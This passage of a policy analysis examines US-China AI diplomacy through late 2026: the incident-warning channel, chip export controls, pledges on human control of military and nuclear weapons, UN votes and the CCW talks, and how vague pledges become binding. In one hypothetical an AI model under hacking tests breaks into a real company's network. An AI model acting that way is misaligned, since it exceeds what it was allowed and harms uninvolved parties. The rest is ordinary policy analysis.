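Neither government is known to have reported a separate round of the dialogue by early December 2026. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn. The answer fits the move from the foreign ministry to the trade negotiators, but it also meant the ministry did not have to confirm a date.

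Abiri, who wrote about the regulation race, published an article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November about what the United States and China should discuss next. The article still described the next dialogue as due that month, although the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was already over.

Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would "advance" the dialogue. They may also have met privately, though it would be odd to conceal this round when both governments had publicised the one in New York. Or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce would probably have to wait until then. The AI dialogue could easily be postponed until then too.

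A missed date would be a small failure, but it would matter somewhat because a meeting is among the easiest commitments for a government to keep. If the round did lapse, it would do little to support the hope that modest pledges lead to firmer ones. A delay of a few weeks would mean much less than the long gap after Geneva.

### What the incident channel leaves open

The September texts provide for a channel but do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require notice and what kind of notice each side would give. Almost two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*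 (2026).

Three hypothetical cases show why an "incident" is hard to define. In the first, an American laboratory is testing a model's hacking skills when the model breaks into a real company's network in Shanghai. Most people would call that an incident, but the laboratory might take days to notice it and longer to tell its own government. In the second, criminals modify a Chinese open model and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio. Neither government controls the modified copy, and the Americans may learn of the attack before the Chinese do, so it is unclear which government should notify the other. In the third, an AI system misreads a military radar and an officer corrects the error before anyone acts. No armed force would want to report such an error, even though the other side would very much want to know about it.

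The timing of warnings is just as unsettled. Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings, but "prompt" could mean an hour or a week. A few days might be soon enough for a biological danger, but an automated cyberattack could be over before diplomats from the two countries could speak.

The Chinese side has at least recognised these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November. The piece, which Wallstreetcn reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argues that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They must then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share,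 and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also warns that the channel cannot remain a verbal promise.

The last item on that list goes further than anything American officials have proposed in public, and neither government has shown any sign that it would accept a penalty for staying silent. A commentary account can also ask for more than its government wants. But the piece suggests that people close to the Chinese team see the channel as more than a gesture. It also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could try out cooperation with China while the federal government moves more slowly. The idea has some appeal because California has most of the leading American laboratories, but a state cannot conduct foreign policy or run a hotline for military emergencies.

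On the earlier scales, the channel scores 1 for precision and 0 for delegation. Someone with access to both governments could tell whether it exists, but not whether either had broken its word by not using it.

Writing in Caixin, Abiri criticizes the incident channel because it begins to work only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but that a belief he had earlier called the Regulation Sacrifice, which is already policy in the United States, stands in the way. An incident channel does not require either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on it in five days.

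### Chips beside the talks

The new chip restrictions came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia on its export blacklist, and that one of them was connected to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

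Earlier meetings also fell close to new US trade restrictions. The Biden administration tightened its chip rules in October 2023, four weeks before Woodside. It announced the semiconductor tariff on the day of the Geneva talks, and in December 2024, about two weeks after Lima, it restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States has issued so many export rules since 2022 that some of them would fall near a summit by chance, so the timing alone does not show that Washington balances each friendly gesture with a hostile one.

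China's response to the restrictions also changed. In Geneva, its officials used a meeting on AI to protest against them. In Shenzhen, three days after new restrictions, Xinhua's account did not mention chips, and Xi asked only that the two sides address each other's economic concerns. China may have accepted that safety and chips are separate subjects, and it may also be less interested in American chips than it was. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own supply, and he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

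Washington has so far refused to bargain over chips and AI safety together. Such a bargain could benefit both countries even if a chip that strengthens China weakens the United States by the same amount, which is a common explanation for why the two have nothing to trade. The chips would serve as payment for safety measures that are worth more to the United States than they take from China. Suppose that a set of these measures benefits the United States by 5 units and sets China back by 2. If the United States in return sold chips that helped China by 3 units and harmed the United States by 3, the United States would end up 2 units better off and China 1.

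The better objection is that China would keep the chips once they arrived but could quietly drop the safety measures a year later, and the United States might not notice. An American official may also think that the chips' military value outweighs the benefit of any safety measure. In the example, no sale would work if the smallest useful shipment harmed the United States by more than 5.

The way the American government divides responsibilities makes a bargain harder still. Bessent leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department decides on export controls, so only Trump could make an offer that combined the two. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chips, but after Shenzhen he played these down and said that everyone was following the president's instructions.

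Bessent also insisted that competition had "nothing to do with" the promise about military operations. The main reason to doubt that the two will stay separate is the lack of news about a November round of talks. No source gives a reason for it, but if China postponed the talks because of the new restrictions, the separation lasted less than a fortnight.

### What friendlier governments sign

In May 2024 China dealt with three governments on AI within eleven days. On 6 May, during Xi's visit to Paris, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. The Geneva talks with the United States followed on 14 May. On 16 May, while the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, was in Beijing, China and Russia published a long joint statement on their whole relationship that included a passage on AI. China's policy can hardly have changed in that time, so the results must have differed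 mostly because of its partners and what each pair wanted.

China and France agreed a single text that supported safe and trustworthy AI and a central role for the UN. In its most definite passages, China said it was willing to take part in the AI summit that France was planning, and China invited France to its AI conference in Shanghai. China sent a vice-premier to Paris the following February and endorsed the summit's statement. The promise was easy to keep, and the arrangement gave each host more important guests.

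The text with Russia is just as vague about safety but more specific about politics. The two governments agreed to hold regular consultations on AI and open-source technology and to coordinate their positions in international bodies. They also opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. This describes American export controls without naming them, so the agreement is partly a plan for dealing with the United States. Both governments became founding members of WAICO two years later, which suggests that they did coordinate, although they might have joined anyway.

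The American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. They planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and said they would consider exchanging staff. The testing clause scores 2 for precision because a reader could check whether the test had happened. By June the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. In November and December the institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of that model and of OpenAI's o1.

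Of the four pairs, Britain and the United States have the clearest record of finished technical work. The memorandum may be only partly responsible. Britain had been building its testing institute since 2023, and companies voluntarily gave it access to their models, so much of the testing would probably have gone ahead without an agreement. Only the sharing of results clearly depended on the two governments, and this was a fairly small step because their officials had exchanged secrets for eighty years.

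Trade disputes also disrupted technology cooperation between the United States and Britain. In September 2025 the two countries signed a broader Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. Under its terms, the deal was not legally binding and its operation depended on progress in a separate trade deal. In December the United States suspended work on it because of disagreements over issues including food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. The British case therefore weakens the idea that linking technology to other disputes is specific to rivals, since any government with something valuable to withhold may do the same.

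None of these four relationships has produced a binding agreement on AI, so legal weakness is not peculiar to rivals either. The United States and China do stand apart in having no shared text on AI, but rivalry alone cannot explain this. The two governments published a joint statement on climate change on 14 November 2023, one day before their leaders met at Woodside, and another on tariffs in May 2025. They can agree on wording when they have settled what the subject is, but they have not settled it for AI. One side began with safety and the other with safety, access and the export controls, and they still use different names for the technology.

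The promises differ more clearly in content. The British and American institutes agreed to examine models together. France and China promised to attend each other's events, and Russia and China promised to take the same side in international meetings. The United States and China agreed to warn each other. An incident channel is of little use to governments that already talk every day and do not suspect each other of an attack. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a danger that mainly concerns rivals.

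Four pairs are a small sample, and Britain and the United States are unusually close even for allies. But the comparison suggests that a better measure of progress between Washington and Beijing would be a modest version of the British memorandum, such as an agreement between both countries' experts to run one named test on a model anyone can download. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or export chips. Each government could publish the results, and both accounts would have to describe the same experiment.

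## Military and nuclear uses of AI

Rival states have broadly agreed less as a promise comes closer to armed force, as we would expect if they make only promises that don't limit their power. The United States, China and Russia have all accepted general texts on civilian AI and let expert reports on autonomous weapons pass by consensus, but they have never all voted for a UN resolution on military AI. The exception to this pattern is the most dangerous military decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have each promised in writing, in nearly the same words, to keep humans in control of that decision.

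### What "human control" can mean

Human control in the strictest sense means that a person approves each strike, as when the crew of a remotely piloted drone watches a target on a screen and decides whether to fire. In a looser form, the machine fires unless somebody stops it. American warships have carried one such weapon, the Phalanx gun, since 1980. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises.

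A person can also set the rules beforehand and leave the weapon to apply them. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Someone chose the area and the type of radar, but not the particular radar. The idea of human control can be stretched to cover every weapon, because people design every weapon and a commander sends it into action.

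Requiring a person to approve each strike is a military disadvantage. If a ship detects five missiles 20 kilometres away, each flying at one kilometre a second, they will arrive in 20 seconds. An officer who takes five seconds to approve each shot needs 25. If the weapon is far from its operator, approval also needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that can finish an attack after the operator loses contact.

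Approval can also mean very little in practice. If an AI system proposes 200 targets in an eight-hour shift, an officer who reviews them all without a break has less than two and a half minutes for each.

Governments have chosen their wording with these differences in mind. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders and officials to decide what is appropriate. In a 2022 paper for the weapons talks in Geneva, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal systems that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would probably not cover a weapon that a person could switch off.

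The Geneva draft of March 2026 combined the two main terms into "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). It applied the phrase to weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. People can't approve each strike by such a weapon, so they have to control it mostly through limits they set in advance.

Vague wording is easier to agree to because every government can interpret it to allow the weapons it already has and some it has not designed yet. A strict promise might also hurt one side more than the other. A force with few trained operators or unreliable radio links would lose more by giving up autonomous weapons, and each government may suspect that it would be the one to lose more.

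### "Any military decisions" or a "major military operation"

Bessent made two promises in his television remarks after the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which is a very demanding promise. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is very easy to keep.

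Read literally, "any military decisions" would include a Phalanx gun firing automatically, a program blocking an intruder from a military network, and the choice of a route for a supply truck. If "involved" means that a person approves each decision, both armed forces would have to switch off systems they have relied on for years, which neither president is likely to have intended. Both can carry on as before if it means only that a person set the rules.

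The later wording is weaker in two ways. It covers only major operations, and it requires a person only at the launch. A general could order an attack on an island and release a thousand drones that pick their own targets for three days. This would keep the promise because a human launched the operation, even though nobody approved any of the strikes. No government is known to want a computer to start a war, so on this reading the promise requires almost nothing.

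The word "major" also leaves out the incidents most likely to happen by accident. An autonomous boat that fires on a coastguard vessel in the South China Sea could start a crisis between the two countries, but few officers would call a single shot a major operation.

### Who joined the declaration and the summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with a meeting in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the meeting's call to action. Russia was not invited. The call was general, and much of it described the subject without committing anyone to anything. For example, Natorski quotes its statement that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations".

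At the same summit the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. The declaration has no legal force, but it is more practical than the call to action. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration had 47 endorsers in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024, including many American allies but not China or Russia.

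The February version also contained a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the November version did not. Perhaps the non-nuclear states saw little point in endorsing a promise that applied to only a few governments.

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" that restored the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later in Lima, China published its own sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to have objected to the idea. It may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, its broader nuclear wording, or the group of governments endorsing it. China had also stayed out of the Seoul statement on severe AI risks in May 2024.

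According to news reports, about 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

China joined when the text was general and stayed out once it became detailed, as the expectation about military power predicts. The United States endorsed both texts and stayed out only after its government had changed. Military AI was no more central to American power in 2026 than in 2024, so the subject alone cannot explain why the United States stayed out.

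### How the three powers voted at the UN

The General Assembly's votes can be compared more directly, because all three powers vote on the same text. The 2023 figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* covers the three votes of 1 December 2025. These lists name only opponents and abstainers, so a "yes" in the table means that a country was in neither group and almost certainly voted in favour.

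| Subject and year | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee vote) | 164, 5, 8 | Yes | No | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Yes | No | Abstained |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | No | No | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | No | No | Abstained |

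The UN resolutions that the United States opposed in 2025 made only modest demands. The one on military AI provided for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The one on autonomous weapons called on states to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had supported a similar text on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its explanation for the change, which was that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". This is an objection to UN authority, and it would apply equally to a resolution on any other subject. Trump made nearly the same objection at APEC a year later, while speaking about AI in general.

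Other states did not follow the Americans. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, published a notice titled *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The notice is undated but appears to refer to the committee vote of autumn 2026.

The 2025 votes fit the expectation that states agree less on AI the closer its use is to military power. Nine states opposed the nuclear text and 44 abstained, far more than for either of the other two texts. But a vote on civilian AI in November 2026 split the UN much more deeply. A committee of the Assembly approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and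 had left out military uses, according to Kommersant, which reported 42 abstentions. The draft even included a clause on respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems.

That vote was partly about the UN's role in AI, and the draft probably also lost some Western votes because of its sponsors. States can evidently disagree about a civilian text as strongly as about a weapon if they dislike its sponsors or the authority it would give to the UN. A count of votes also gives equal weight to a state with no autonomous weapons and one that is building thousands. The positions of the three powers are more informative, and none of them voted "yes" on both autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

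### What the weapons conference decided in November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including all three powers. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

Many governments want a new protocol, though the tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that are merely open to negotiating one. Most proposals would not ban autonomous weapons completely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, favours banning the most unacceptable ones and limiting the others. ICRC (2026) argues that clear rules would also save developers from costly redesigns.

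In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. The group works by consensus, so the three powers had at least not blocked the reference to human control. Campaigners complained that the group's report did not deal adequately with weapons designed to strike people. The review conference that November had to decide whether to make human control a duty.

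The UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

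The text got weaker over three days. The table's account comes from Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
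| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold supports a treaty, and his account of who objected to which word depends partly on what delegates told him, because the last sessions were closed. He reports that Russia's head of delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. There is little dispute about the outcome. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

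The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start, and states could settle disputes by vote. The weapons experts have neither advantage, and either the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

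None of these reports lists China among the states that held up the text, but this is weak evidence that China supported it. When one objection is enough to hold up a text, a government that shares the objection can stay quiet and let another state take the blame. China's three abstentions on autonomous weapons suggest that it wanted to avoid choosing a side.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both judgements are fair. The experts had previously worked only on the elements of a possible instrument and now have to draft the instrument itself, but the parties did not decide what it will require.

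### Why nuclear launch is the exception

Speed matters much less in a nuclear launch than in defending a ship. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and both countries have submarines that could retaliate after an attack. A leader would therefore gain little by saving a minute, and a mistake could kill millions of people. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one, a check that would be missing from a system that launched automatically on such a warning.

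The leaders who promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons also have a personal reason to do so, because automating it would take power away from them. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and in China the authority rests with the Communist Party's top leaders.

The Brookings writers were right that each government wanted human control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop". The Lima agreement is therefore poor evidence that the two governments would accept limits on weapons they want to use.

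But stating a shared preference can still help to preserve it. Suppose that a state gets 10 points if both sides keep humans in control, 0 if only its rival automates, and 6 if it automates itself, whatever the rival does. It should keep humans in control if it thinks the chance that its rival will automate is below 40 percent. A statement that lowered its estimate from 50 to 30 percent would therefore change its choice. In the testing game, by contrast, each state did better in a single round by testing less, whatever the other did, so a statement alone would not have changed its choice.

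But a government that planned to automate would make the same statement, so the statement should shift its rival's estimate only a little. That small shift is enough only if the rival was already close to the threshold.

Preferences can also change. In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed an automated response system because faster weapons were shortening the time for a decision. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch on warning of an attack, before the missiles land, which would put Beijing under more time pressure too. A promise that required nothing of a government in 2024 could become demanding in ten years, and the government might then find it harder to drop the promise than it would have been to refuse to make it.

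The UN General Assembly took note of the Lima statement in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the nuclear resolution in the table above, and urged other governments to make similar declarations. It also noted a promise by France and Britain to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Russia has joined neither the statement nor the promise. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, built to pass on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the leadership, and it may not want to explain how much control people have over the system.

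France, Britain and the United States nevertheless voted against the resolution. RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, though it thinks the text created a useful forum for further talks. These states cannot all have been against human control, since four of them had publicly promised it and the Assembly was quoting their words. But the resolution went further than those promises by demanding human control over whole command, control and communications systems and urging nuclear-weapon states to publish how they would ensure it. Its opening lines also tie the subject to the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers rarely let the Assembly press on them.

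Little other nuclear diplomacy accompanies the Lima promise. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said in May that Xi had responded positively to a proposal for "denuclearization", but the Chinese foreign minister's account of the summit did not mention nuclear arms control (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The Shenzhen promise would include a nuclear strike if it covers every major operation, but only according to the American account.

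The Lima commitment also doesn't cover the tasks for which armed forces are most likely to use AI, such as combining satellite and radar data into a warning. The General Assembly was concerned that AI used for these tasks could mislead decision-makers and leave them less time to respond. A president who had ten minutes to decide and relied on a false warning from an AI system would still control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the commitment requires.

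## How vague pledges become binding, and how often

The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is no firmer two years later. It is too soon to call this a failure, because some well-known binding rules took ten or twenty years to grow out of vague texts, which is consistent with Abbott and Snidal's theory of soft law. Pledges have become binding by four main routes, one of which has already produced a new institution for AI. It is much harder to say how often this happens, because people mostly remember the pledges that became binding.

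### A framework treaty, then protocols

A framework convention sets up regular meetings of the parties. They can then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties with specific limits. A state that joined the framework can refuse a protocol. But a protocol is easier to negotiate than the framework was, because the parties already have a secretariat, a shared vocabulary and a date for their next meeting.

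The ozone treaties are the best-known success. In Vienna in March 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but no cuts in the chemicals that damage it. They also asked the UN's environment programme to organise talks on a protocol and to hold the final conference in 1987 if possible. That May, three British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on schedule in September 1987, and industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the century.

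The Antarctic ozone "hole" alarmed the public, although scientists did not confirm that CFCs were causing it until after governments had agreed to the Montreal Protocol. It also helped that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, fearing that the United States would otherwise restrict American companies alone. The protocol also limited trade with countries that did not join.

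The Montreal Protocol's first cuts were shallow, as Downs and colleagues argue. But the parties could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed with a two-thirds vote and no new ratifications, and in 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. So a modest promise can lead to a deep one if the agreement includes an easy way to strengthen it.

### A declaration, then a treaty

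Governments that start with a declaration need more steps to reach a binding treaty. A committee drafts treaty articles based on the declaration, governments negotiate them, and each state then decides whether to sign and ratify.

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The same day it asked its Human Rights Commission to keep working on a binding covenant, which took another 18 years. Western governments cared most about civil and political rights, and communist governments about economic and social ones. In 1952 the Assembly decided to write two covenants instead of one.

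Decolonisation broke the deadlock. The UN grew from 58 members in 1948 to 122 in 1966, and many of the new members wanted binding rules against racial discrimination and colonial rule. The Assembly adopted a treaty on racial discrimination in December 1965 and both covenants a year later. The covenants came into force in 1976.

Of the two UN human rights covenants, the United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Dividing human rights between two treaties let each country join one, but each is legally bound mainly to the rights it already preferred to emphasize. An AI treaty could be split in the same way, into one text on safety and another on access.

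Pledges can become binding much faster. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) cites two declarations on the Baltic Sea, from 1988 and 1992, that prepared the way for a binding convention on its marine environment in 1992. But the Baltic states were neighbours that shared a polluted sea, and the Cold War ended while they were negotiating.

### A pledge with a permanent body

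A pledge can also become firmer without becoming law. Governments agree to meet again and review what they have done. The meetings become regular, the governments set up a secretariat, and either the secretariat or the governments themselves begin to check whether the pledge is being kept.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best example for rivals, because both Cold War blocs signed it. Its 35 signatories promised to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, but nobody could inspect the manoeuvres. The Act also scheduled a follow-up meeting in Belgrade, and more followed. In Stockholm in 1986, the same governments lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and allowed one another to send inspectors, whom the host could not refuse. The following year American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

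The change came from Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West, so he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had treated as spying. In 1990, after communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, the participants created a secretariat, and in 1995 the conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. As Bradley and colleagues point out, it still rests entirely on nonbinding agreements.

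On the scales described earlier, precision rose while obligation hardly changed. But in a body that works by consensus, any member can block a decision. Russia blocked the renewal of the organisation's monitoring mission in Ukraine in March 2022, a month after its full-scale invasion.

### A pledge written into domestic law

States can make a pledge binding without a treaty. Officials agree on a standard, each government writes it into its own laws or regulations, and domestic regulators and courts enforce it.

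Bank regulation took this route. In 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, the central banks of the main industrial economies set up a committee of bank supervisors in Basel. Its standards have no legal force. When Mexico could not pay its foreign debts in 1982, many American banks turned out to have too little capital to absorb large losses. Congress wanted them to hold more, but the banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese competitors that held less. This is the same problem as in the testing game with a race.

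The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard for bank capital in January 1987. Since every large bank wanted to operate in New York and London, other governments had a strong reason to join the agreement. In July 1988 the Basel committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. American regulators and the European Community turned the committee's standard into binding rules in 1989, and more than a hundred countries later adopted some version of it.

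Domestic law is quick to make but can be undone just as quickly. The United States treated its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, and Bradley and colleagues describe how President Barack Obama carried it out by waiving sanctions under a power Congress had already given him. Because this required no new law, President Trump could restore the sanctions in 2018 without one. By contrast, the Basel rules lasted partly because regulators wrote them into standing regulations and banks reorganised their business around them.

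### Why the UN cyber norms stalled

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace. Under the norms, states should not, among other things, knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure with a cyber operation or attack its computer emergency response teams. On 23 December the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

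More than ten years later the norms are still voluntary. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, mainly over whether to spell out how the law of self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. In 2018 Russia and the United States each got the Assembly to set up a separate group, and both groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021. Governments made some progress on delegation in 2025, when they agreed to create a permanent forum.

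One obstacle is that all three powers use the tools that stricter norms would restrict. They also want different things. Russia has called for a new treaty that would cover the control of information, while the United States has argued that existing law is enough. A government can also usually deny a cyberattack, at least for a while, so a state that kept the rules could not be confident that its rivals did too.

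The UN's 2024 cybercrime treaty was easier to agree on, probably because it mainly targets criminals rather than armed forces and spies. For the same reason, governments would probably find it easier to agree on AI rules against misuse by private groups than on rules for their own laboratories and weapons.

The Ukrainian blackout did not produce firmer rules, although it was the sort of shock that people expect to do so. This may be because it showed what one rival was willing to do to a neighbour, rather than a danger that all the rivals faced. The ozone hole, by contrast, threatened everybody, and nobody had caused it on purpose.

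### How often pledges harden

There is no known count of the vague international pledges governments have made, or of the share that became binding. The closest is a collection by Bradley and colleagues of more than 3,000 nonbinding American agreements from about three decades, many obtained through freedom of information requests. They sorted the agreements by features such as subject, wording and the agency responsible. These features describe each agreement at the time governments made it, so they can't be used to calculate how often such agreements later became binding.

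The article's figures give a rough upper limit on how often the agreements became treaties. From 1993 to 2022, American presidents sent the Senate about 330 treaties. Even if each had grown out of a different agreement in the databases, only about one agreement in nine would have become a treaty. The true share must be far lower, since many treaties had no such origin and the databases are incomplete. But this leaves out binding agreements that presidents make without the Senate's consent, which are much more common. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 a year, and Barack Obama signed 148.

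Both kinds of binding agreement have become rarer, and nonbinding agreements have increasingly replaced them. In 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". If the United States prefers nonbinding texts even for its most important agreements, an AI agreement may stay nonbinding for reasons that have little to do with AI.

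An official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division told Bradley and colleagues that nonbinding agreements are "trust-building exercises". His office uses them with China, India and Russia, and might want a binding agreement once a relationship has developed. As of 2021, the United States had binding competition agreements with Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan and Mexico. So even in antitrust, which is much less sensitive than military AI, these exercises had not yet led to a binding agreement with China or Russia.

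Rivals sometimes want a legally binding agreement because they don't trust each other. When President George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding deal on nuclear weapons, Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to secure the American commitment. The treaty took effect in 2003.

Vague pledges become binding less often than the famous examples suggest. Suppose ten of 100 vague pledges become binding, and historians write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. A reader who knows only those 17 cases will find that nearly half became binding, when the real rate is one in ten. The ozone, human rights, Helsinki and Basel pledges are all well known because of what they led to.

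None of the six AI texts that the United States and China both joined has become binding. This is weak evidence about the long run. If each text had an independent 30 percent chance of becoming binding by now, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that none had.

### The Council of Europe's convention

AI already has a framework treaty, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

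The Council of Europe's convention on AI is not yet in force. The treaty register on the Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl, lists a single ratification, by the European Union in May 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*). According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention requires five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members.

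The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but not ratified it. China has not signed it and took no part in the negotiations, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022.

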